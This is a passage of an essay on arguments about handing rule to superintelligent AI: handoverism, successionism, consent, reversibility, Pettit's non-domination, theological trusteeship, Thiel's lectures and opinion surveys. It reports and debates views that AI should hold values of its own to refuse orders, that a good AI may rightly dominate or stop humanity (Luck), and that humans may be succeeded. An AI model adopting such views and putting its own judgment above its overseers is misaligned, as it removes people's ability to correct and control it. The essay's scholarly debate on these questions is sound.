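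Levandowski is the only source for his membership figure, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated but nobody seems to have confirmed. In The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist who looked for the congregation online found a Reddit group with 342 members, including the journalist. Levandowski could still be right, since his followers might not use Reddit.

### The argument that the wiser should rule

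People can want an AI ruler without worshipping it. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda, a candidate for mayor in a suburb of Tokyo, put a robot with a woman's face on his posters and came third. Wendland reports that voters in several countries who supported an AI thought it would be more rational, fairer and harder to corrupt than a human, and would not draw a pension.

These answers rest on the argument that the wiser should govern and that AI will be wiser. The first premise resembles Aquinas's principle that higher intellects should direct lower ones. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports how people in the AI industry make the argument. They say that once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. They add that if AI also became better than people at curing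 diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

The argument is hardest to answer from the point of view of the governed. Suppose an AI health minister would prevent 20,000 more deaths a year than a human one. A human who kept the job would have to explain to 20,000 families why it was so valuable to have a human in it. Appealing to humanity's right to rule would not comfort them much, because hardly any of them have ever ruled anything. In a country of 40 million voters, each of them would give up one vote in 40 million, and in return a parent who would otherwise have died might live.

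A few people have usually ruled the rest, and some of those rulers have been murderers. Pope Leo XIV fears that obedient AI would make a small group even more powerful. Supporters of AI rule can share this fear and conclude that AI should have good values of its own, so that it could refuse a tyrant's orders.

In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) thinks that successes like the health minister's could lead to a "technocratic theocracy", in which people leave decisions to a superintelligent AI because they believe it cannot be wrong. Nobody checks a calculator that multiplies two five-digit numbers, and Uyar expects people to trust a superintelligent AI in the same way in every field. In one example, an AI has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others, and by then nobody questions its ethics. It then decides that 100 named people must die the next day for the good of future generations.

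Uyar regards this as a danger, and the example of the calculator helps explain why. People can safely trust a calculator because anyone can check its answers by hand, and millions of schoolchildren have. Nobody could check the claim about the 100 people, since the generations who would benefit have not been born. The AI's success at ending wars would be weak evidence about whom it ought to kill.

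### Handover and succession

In San Francisco, the hope that AI will govern is called "handover" or "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a future in which humanity cedes control to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort, but no longer decides where its civilisation is going. Parekh (2026), in the investor's newsletter *AI*, adds that people would cede control "gently, and by choice", without a takeover. Handover is therefore an abdication that its supporters do not consider wrong.

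Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that sets out several versions of handover. Alexander seems to favour the one called "God", in which people could prompt a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Parekh lists four alternatives, called "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman".

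Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support AI handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the estimate, so it is a rough impression at best.

Some of those who expect a handover do not want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer an outcome other than rule by AI, but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that he feared extinction more. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he said that people in the industry agree on it because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline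 Humans* (2026) reports that he despises it. Ball points out that anyone who had accepted it five or ten years ago would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause much more unemployment than they have.

That is a fair point against confident timetables. It is less reassuring about who governs, because people can keep their jobs but lose their say in decisions, as when a caseworker accepts whatever figure the software gives. Ball concedes that he may be wrong, and that we may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism if AI-run companies start to outcompete human ones.

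Successionists go further than handover and would accept a future without humans. Teslo considers the position uncommon but has overheard people say that everyone could disappear if something better took our place. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which Teslo quotes, claims that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are an intermediate step. Elon Musk first became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk now describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for the species that started it.

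The best case for successionism is an analogy between AI and children. Good parents do not mind if their children surpass them, and they hope to be outlived by them. If knowledge, love and joy are what matter, it should not matter whether the beings who have them are made of flesh, just as it did not matter that Adam was made of clay.

But this argument depends on AI that can feel joy, and nobody has shown that any AI can. If superintelligent machines felt nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it. Even if they did feel joy, their being better than humans would not be a reason for humans to disappear, just as parents have no reason to die when their children turn out well.

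### Making room for greater minds

Kawuki Mukasa, a retired Anglican priest who now looks after a parish in Brampton, Ontario, would welcome minds greater than ours but does not call for humans to hand over rule to them. Mukasa wrote five essays on AI for The Anglican, a Canadian church newspaper. The first, *Why our theologies keep ending with us*, criticises the "anthropoterminal impulse", the habit of assuming that the story of the cosmos ends when humanity's does.

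In the second essay, published in The Anglican, Mukasa compares human-level AI to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Religious people have treated intelligence as the sign that humans are like God. Mukasa argues that once other minds can reason and make moral decisions, humans will lose their privileged link with the divine and "no longer occupy the top rung of the ladder". In Mukasa's view, churches that dismissed a self-aware AI because it was not human would repeat the exclusions of colonialism and slavery.

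The case for rule by superhuman AI is a serious challenge to Christians who locate God's image in intelligence. It has less force against the royal reading, in which God appoints humans to an office. Christians who believe in angels also never thought that humans were the highest created beings.

In the third essay, again in The Anglican, Mukasa redefines stewardship as helping every kind of mind to thrive without controlling it. Humans are "elder intelligences" who guide younger ones. In this view, AI systems might be partners in moral deliberation, and God might become present among them in some way comparable to the incarnation. The fourth essay, The Anglican's *We can be worthy ancestors*, draws on African ideas about ancestors and treats alignment as passing on wisdom to minds we will never meet. In the last, The Anglican's *We can deepen our sense of the divine, if we try*, humans have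 become participants in a larger story, and God's promises are no longer only for them.

This leaves open who would decide when humans and AI disagreed. The comparison with parents gives AI only limited authority over humans, because grown children need not obey their parents but do not normally govern them either. If elderly parents can no longer manage their affairs, a court may appoint a son or daughter as guardian, but the child cannot make that decision. The comparison with ancestors is riskier, because ancestors are dead and their descendants have inherited everything. Taken literally, it would support successionism, which Mukasa rules out by writing that the aim is not to erase humanity.

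### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had formed a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions, a company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described one possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".

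Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trained its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He argued that an autocracy might also make decisions faster, but that this would not justify having one. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about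 human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagree about how much the denial settles. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the 2023 slide had full company approval. Williams does not believe Amodei, and argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

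Amodei's main defence is that AI governing society is different from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Most of the remarks Mills quotes are about tasks. The one about distributing resources is about governing, since deciding who gets what is a large part of it. But Amodei offered it as one possibility, and he also told interviewers that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions. The published remarks therefore show that he would give AI some very important work, but not that he wants it to rule.

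The distinction is sound but hard to maintain at scale. An AI that handles one visa application from beginning to end has completed a task, but if it handles all 600,000 applications a year and no official reads any of them, it largely decides who may live in the country.

Mowshowitz thinks nobody in the dispute has a good alternative to handover except not building superintelligent AI. The researcher Boaz Barak proposes using aligned AI to monitor and contain misaligned AI while people stay in control. He admits that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and does not know a good way to do that.

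### Consent

Teslo asks where most of humanity's consent would come into a handover to AI. Williams reports that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of already acting without the people's consent.

A supporter could answer that nobody consented to the present order either. A child born in France never agreed to French law. But when she grows up she can vote against the government, campaign to change the law or move to Belgium. A single AI that permanently governed the whole world would take away all three options.

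Suppose 70% of voters in a national referendum chose permanent rule by AI. The other 30% could not try again in a few years, as they could after an ordinary election, and neither could any of the 70% who changed their minds. The vote would also bind people born fifty years later. C. S. Lewis made a similar complaint about any generation with the power to shape its descendants. Amodei's two principles would conflict here, because the voters would be using a legitimate democratic process to give up self-determination. A believer who thinks humans are God's vice-regents would object even to a unanimous vote, because in that view humans have no right to give the office away.

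In practice, AI may come to rule without a vote. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations of every kind, whatever their original goals, end up speeding up AI and "giving more of oneself to it". A hospital, a bank and a ministry might each agree to buy an AI product without agreeing to rule by AI.

### Taking power back

A supporter could answer much of the objection about consent by making the handover temporary. An island nation, for example, could appoint an AI government for ten years and then vote on whether to keep it. If the islanders could really dismiss the AI, they would have delegated power without losing it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, they would still be able to set their own goals and reach them.

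After ten years, though, most of the officials who once wrote the island's budget have retired, and nobody under 35 has ever worked on one. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives a small example of how this happens. A friend asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a scripted attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. He had never run the game, but after a couple of days of prompts he had a world record. He could presumably get another the same way, but not without Claude. The islanders would be free to vote the AI out, but each year they would have more reason to fear doing so. They would also rely on the AI for most of what they knew about how well it had governed.

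Alexander's version assumes that people would first make sure the AI was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could, and a mistake in a permanent handover could not be undone. If a nation is 95% sure that an AI is good, a permanent handover still has a one in twenty chance of giving it a bad ruler forever, while a trial that it can end may lead to a few bad years.

The best reply is that people also die because of waiting, as the losses of the 20,000 families show. But AI could save many of those lives without governing. An AI-designed cancer drug works just as well if a human regulator approves it, and a health minister can adopt an AI's plan for preventing deaths. Handing rule to AI would save additional lives only where humans would have acted too slowly or refused good advice. That number might be large, since ministers do refuse good advice, but it is much smaller than the total that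 supporters tend to count.

### Who chooses the AI's values

The voters who liked the idea of an AI mayor wanted a ruler with no interests of its own. Wendland points out that behind the robot on the posters was a real person, Matsuda, who had a political agenda and said he would let the AI make the important decisions. Whoever chose and instructed the AI would have shaped those decisions in advance.

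Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* warns that legislators hand their power to party leaders or powerful interest groups if they use AI mainly to write those groups' policies into law. AI could also help each legislator listen to more voters. In both cases, who sets up the system matters more than how capable it is.

Alexander would have people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI was aligned, but "our" could mean eight billion people or the staff of one company. Suppose an AI had to divide a dead farmer's land between his daughter, who had worked on it for twenty years, and three landless families. It could predict the harvest under either plan, but that would not settle how to weigh her work against their need. Its developers' choices in training would probably influence the answer, even if they had never considered such a case.

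A supporter can reply that a superhuman AI might know more than we do about ethics as well as farming. Humans once accepted slavery, and they may be just as wrong about something today. If so, an AI that only reflected its makers' values would repeat their mistake, so it ought to work out better ones for itself. But it would be hard to know when it had. We learn little about the AI's judgment when it agrees with us, and if it disagrees, we may not be able to tell a moral discovery from a fault in its training.

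Human reformers have had the same difficulty getting people to believe them. The British abolitionists who began organising in 1787 had no authority to rule, so they had to persuade the public and Parliament, which did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833. An AI that made a moral discovery could likewise publish its reasons and let people argue about them. That would be slow, and people still enslaved in 1820 would have had good reason to welcome a wise ruler who freed them at once. But many of the slave owners who already ruled them claimed to be wiser than they were, and defended slavery on that ground.

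## What the religious readings add to the secular arguments

Most objections to rule by AI concern harm, error or lack of consent. We can test whether theology has its own objection by imagining a country with none of these problems. Thirty years ago its voters chose an AI government in a fair referendum. The AI sets the taxes, writes the laws and appoints the judges. It harms no one, tells the truth, and lets people worship and argue as they like. In one version, the AI is removable, meaning that voters can dismiss it at any election and it would go. In another, it is entrenched, meaning that nobody could remove it if it refused to go, though it has never refused anything.

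Many secular arguments do not apply here. Carlsmith's argument is about misaligned AI, and this AI is not misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will neglect people they no longer need, but this government neglects nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The removable AI meets both conditions, so even campaigners against superintelligence would have to allow it.

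### Freedom under a kind master

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are not free. Sparrow's argument rests on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to follow the interests and opinions of the people affected.

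By this definition the entrenched AI dominates its citizens, however good its laws are. The referendum does not change that, because Pettit's theory requires that people be able to contest decisions effectively and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. The AI's good character does not change it either. If the AI could turn on people whenever it wanted to, they would depend on its goodwill and have a reason to flatter it. Only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave them free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

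That is a complete objection to a government that harms no one, and it does not rely on theology. It is much weaker against the removable AI, because people who can remove their government have the check Pettit wants, even if they never use it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that existing AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, but voters who could dismiss the AI could also make it account for itself. Because the secular objection is weaker in this case, the removable AI is the better test of whether theology adds anything.

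### Authority that is not the holder's to give away

If humans hold their authority in trust, as both the royal reading of Genesis and the Qur'an's amana suggest, even a fair vote to hand it over may be void. Some religious leaders already argue this way about weapons. In April 2026, 20 of them wrote to Congress that a decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). They also complained that the Pentagon's rule on human judgment was vague and that the defense secretary could change it alone. But their main claim would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

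The nearest secular idea is an inalienable right, which a person cannot give up even willingly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to stop being free. His argument would count against voting for the entrenched AI but not against voting for the removable one, because voters can still change their minds about the removable one.

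John Locke came closer to the idea of a trust. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that a legislature cannot transfer the power to make laws, because the people only delegated that power to it. A parliament that handed its work to an AI without asking the people would break this rule. In the imagined country, though, the people themselves decided, and Locke recognised no earthly authority above them. The religious argument holds that the people's own power is delegated by God, so they cannot transfer it any more than Locke's parliament could. Locke himself thought that people could not enslave themselves partly because they were God's property, so one classic defence of inalienable rights was already theological.

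The trust adds to Mill's and Locke's arguments a limit on what everybody together may do, even when they all agree and keep agreeing. But Genesis 1 includes no terms about delegating the trust. Believers have lived for centuries under kings they could not remove, and they did not conclude that humanity had broken its trust, since the kings were human. A believer could also describe the voters with the removable AI as trustees who have hired a very good manager. The trust therefore clearly forbids the entrenched AI, but it forbids the removable AI only if the voters have stopped supervising it.

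### A fault with no victim

Suppose citizens have mostly stopped taking part in government. Elections still take place, but turnout has fallen to 6%, and nobody outside a few universities has read a budget in twenty years. Secular critics could call this negligent because the AI might change without anyone noticing. That charge fails if the citizens have excellent evidence that the AI will not change, but a believer who accepts the readings of abdication in the earlier cases would still say that they are at fault.

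Immanuel Kant comes nearest to saying, without appealing to God's command, that people do wrong when they give up rule. His essay on enlightenment (1784) blamed people for their own immaturity when they let a book think for them or a pastor act as their conscience out of laziness or cowardice. Yet Kant was willing to live under a king who let his subjects argue as much as they liked, provided they obeyed, and the AI offers its citizens the same terms. Aristotle thought that a citizen's life included a share in ruling, so on his view the voters have lost something they may regret, but they haven't wronged anyone.

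The believer's charge is more like one against a widower who promised his dying wife that he would bring up their daughter, then sent the girl to an excellent boarding school and never visited. She is happy there and grows up well, but he has still broken his promise and wronged his wife, who gave him the task. If God gave humans the work of ruling, the voters have wronged God in a similar way by handing it over, even though their hospitals are good.

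The clearest thing theology adds is the charge that humans are at fault for giving up a task God gave them. This allows someone to object to an AI that humans could still remove, even when its results are excellent and nobody on earth complains. It also gives people who regard their loss of influence as a fault a reason to start reading the budget again, whereas people who regard it as an accident of technology may simply wait for a technical repair. But blame can fall on the wrong people. A mother who voted for the AI because it would treat her son's leukaemia has less to answer for than the politicians who had run the hospitals so badly. The charge also has no force for anyone who thinks that nobody gave humans the task.

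### Deputies who were never sovereign

A vice-regent answers to someone, so keeping humanity in total control was never the right goal. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reaches a similar view by applying Sparrow's argument to God. Sparrow argues that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would dominate them. God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him or look him in the eye as an equal. His goodness would not answer the objection, since Sparrow does not accept goodness as a defence of AI. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore also want God not to exist, so a believer cannot simply use it against the entrenched AI.

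Luck resolves the problem by denying that people should want complete freedom. In one imagined future, humanity has an AI that cannot act against human interests. New technology makes people decadent, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. They go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In a second future, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, although the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while someone can still stop them for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that they should keep it.

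A secular philosopher can also reject human sovereignty, but Luck's argument leads towards accepting the entrenched AI if it is good enough. Luck is not confident that it would be, but hopes not to begrudge its existence if it were. A believer who wants to resist this conclusion has to say that God and the AI differ in standing as well as in goodness. God made humans and appointed them, whereas humans made the AI and no one above them appointed it. Luck's argument leaves out this difference because it deliberately uses a minimal idea of God, as an agent with at least the power, knowledge and goodness of a friendly AI.

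The idea that humans are not sovereign is the riskiest of the three additions. Taken alone, it gives no reason to keep humans in office, because a deputy can have more than one superior. It has to be combined with the idea of the trust, which explains why AI should not be one of those superiors. It is most useful as a reply to the hope that a perfectly obedient AI would solve the problem. If 80% of voters told the removable AI to drain the country's last wetland for golf courses, it would obey, and it would harm no one if only people count. But if humans are vice-regents, they would have to answer to God for the herons that lived there. Secular environmentalists would object too, and a constitution could forbid the drainage, so the only distinctly religious claim left is that no majority could amend the limit.

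### A borrowed apocalypse

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypse in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Ancient apocalyptic writers expected God to defeat evil soon, set up a new kingdom and give the faithful glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution to overcome the limits of the body soon, and expect people to copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world. Both groups consider the outcome certain and good. Moravec also predicts a period of "comfortable tribalism", like Eden, in which machines provide for humans.

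If that is right, believers who see a biblical story unfolding in AI may be recognising something that earlier believers put there. The resemblance would then be poor evidence that the Bible has anything to teach about machines. But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and the readings that find humans at fault do not fit the pattern Geraci describes. An apocalypse happens whatever people do, whereas people can abdicate only if they could have kept ruling.

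Geraci's comparison with Japan is harder to answer. When robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Someone raised with these ideas might not see the AI government as a rival for a rank that belongs to humans. The charge that it has taken their place depends on the belief that God gave humans rule, which comes from particular scriptures.

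### Reasons that other citizens do not share

In *Religious Arguments in the Public Sphere*, Loobuyck and Rummens compare two political philosophers' answers to the question of what a believer may ask of everyone else. John Rawls let citizens bring religious doctrines into political discussion at any time, provided that "in due course" someone gives political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. He placed no such condition on churches, universities and the rest of civil society. Jürgen Habermas lets religious reasons into informal public debate, but requires people to translate them into generally accessible terms before they reach parliament, the courts or government. Believers who cannot translate their reasons may rely on fellow citizens to help.

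Rawls and Habermas disagree about how citizens should reason when they vote. Rawls thought voters have a moral duty, though not a legal one, to reason about constitutional essentials as if they were legislators. Habermas thought it unrealistic to ask this of people whose whole lives rest on faith. Cristina Lafont objects that Habermas gives religious citizens a privilege that secular ones do not have.

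A referendum on who governs is clearly a constitutional question, so Rawls would expect voters to have political reasons for their choice. Suppose a Baptist plumber wants to vote against the AI because God gave the office of ruling to humans. If the AI would be entrenched, she can easily meet Rawls's requirement by adding that the vote would bind people not yet born. If it would be removable, her political reasons are weak. Habermas would let her vote on her faith anyway, but if her party won, it could not ban the AI on that ground alone. So secular critics had already made most of the part of her objection that can be put in secular terms. Theology adds reasons that can guide her vote and her life but cannot justify a law.

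*On Translating Religious Reasons* (2016) rejects the demand to translate religious reasons because the supposedly neutral vocabulary is not neutral. This objection has some merit, since the plumber's opponents have doctrines too. But in *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls applies the same standard to anyone who would decide political questions by their own "religious or secular comprehensive doctrine". By that standard, someone who votes for the AI because he thinks intelligence deserves to rule also owes his neighbours a reason they could share.

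If the plumber loses, she can still ask to be allowed to live by her belief. A state could let communities refuse AI, as Chaudhary proposes, without accepting anyone's theology. Her church could then settle its own disputes with human judges while the rest of the country used AI judges.

### The Antichrist as a regulator

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, has used Christian language to argue against restraining AI. In four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he described critics of AI and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) follows the argument through a repeat of the lectures in Rome and two essays Thiel co-wrote. Thiel thinks a modern Antichrist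 would be a kindly administrator who promised "peace and safety", cited the dangers of AI, nuclear war and climate change, and gathered worldwide power to manage them. In his view, campaigners for treaties and moratoriums are building the Antichrist's government without knowing it.

Thiel takes his picture of the Antichrist largely from a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist brings peace and wins people's affection before their obedience. He offers Catholics a restored papacy, Orthodox Christians a centre of learning and Protestants a biblical institute, and most of them accept. But when an old monk asks him what he believes about Christ, he cannot answer. The story is a more direct objection to rule by an AI that governs well than anything in Genesis, because its villain governs well and by consent but is still the wrong ruler. He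 resembles such an AI at least as closely as he resembles an official who wants companies to test their models.

Lichtenberg takes the theology seriously but observes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist matches the people who want to regulate him. The larger complaint is that the argument closes debate, because people won't discuss the details of a safety rule with someone they consider a servant of the Antichrist. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) is more sympathetic and presents the lectures as expressing a libertarian's fear of a one-world state.

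Thiel's claim, translated into secular terms as Habermas demands, is that any body strong enough to stop AI everywhere would be strong enough to become a tyranny. That worry is reasonable, and people can test it against particular proposals, for example by asking whether an inspector of data centres would need an army. The word "legionnaires" adds only suspicion. Translation would also improve some religious attacks on AI companies. Thiel and the pope read the same Bible and give governments nearly opposite advice, so a biblical image cannot settle a policy without an argument for how it applies.

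### Campaigns and surveys

Religious and secular opponents of superintelligence have found it easy to work together. The October 2025 statement gathered almost 65,000 signatures that month, by the Future of Life Institute's count. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, as well as Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Moore called building superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". The word "immoral" goes further than the statement does. The religious signatories therefore did roughly what Rawls would have advised and signed a text that omits their most distinctive objection.

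The same month, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome on AI ethics. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) quotes its demand that people reject AI systems that replace "human friends, romantic partners, and religious authorities". Ted Peters, the theologian who wrote the article, wants theologians to support secular work on AI and offer "discourse clarification and worldview construction", which is a more modest role than supplying new objections and easier to defend.

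The Future of Life Institute has organised much of this religious work on AI. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* project starts from the estimate that 84% of people follow a traditional religion, while those deciding the future of AI mostly do not. It has helped bring together Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja and 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi. The institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The winners include Islamic scholars who will write a declaration on AI, a Reform Jewish programme for rabbis, a project on Hindu perspectives in India, and a network of about 350 churches.

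Applicants had to propose moral "red lines". The institute let them choose the lines, but it gave the evangelical letter to President Trump as an example and referred them to its own position on AI. The declarations' agreement with the institute, when they appear, will therefore be weak evidence that each tradition reached the same conclusion independently. AI companies seek religious support too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic has been the most publicly assertive and consulted religious leaders on the constitution for its AI. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' efforts, along with a moral obligation they were late to recognise.

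Surveys of believers have mostly covered AI in church. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least monthly, online in September 2025, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Christianity Daily reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, with 67% of those with evangelical beliefs concerned compared with 55% of the rest. Respondents split almost evenly, 44% to 43%, on whether pastors should use AI to prepare sermons.

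The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the next month. Most pastors and practising Christians worried about AI replacing God but still used it, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Among practising Christians, 48% trusted AI to help them grow spiritually.

None of these figures measures how believers would vote on an AI government, but a poll by the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, and Rasmussen Reports asked a version of that question. It surveyed 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, with a margin of error of 3 points. According to The Christian Post, 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority to control public policymaking, as did 55% of self-described conservatives. The poll also reported a figure of 36% for a proposal to let AI control individual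 and family rights, including those over speech and religious practice. These results give religious leaders reason to ask the faithful before assuming they would reject such a government.
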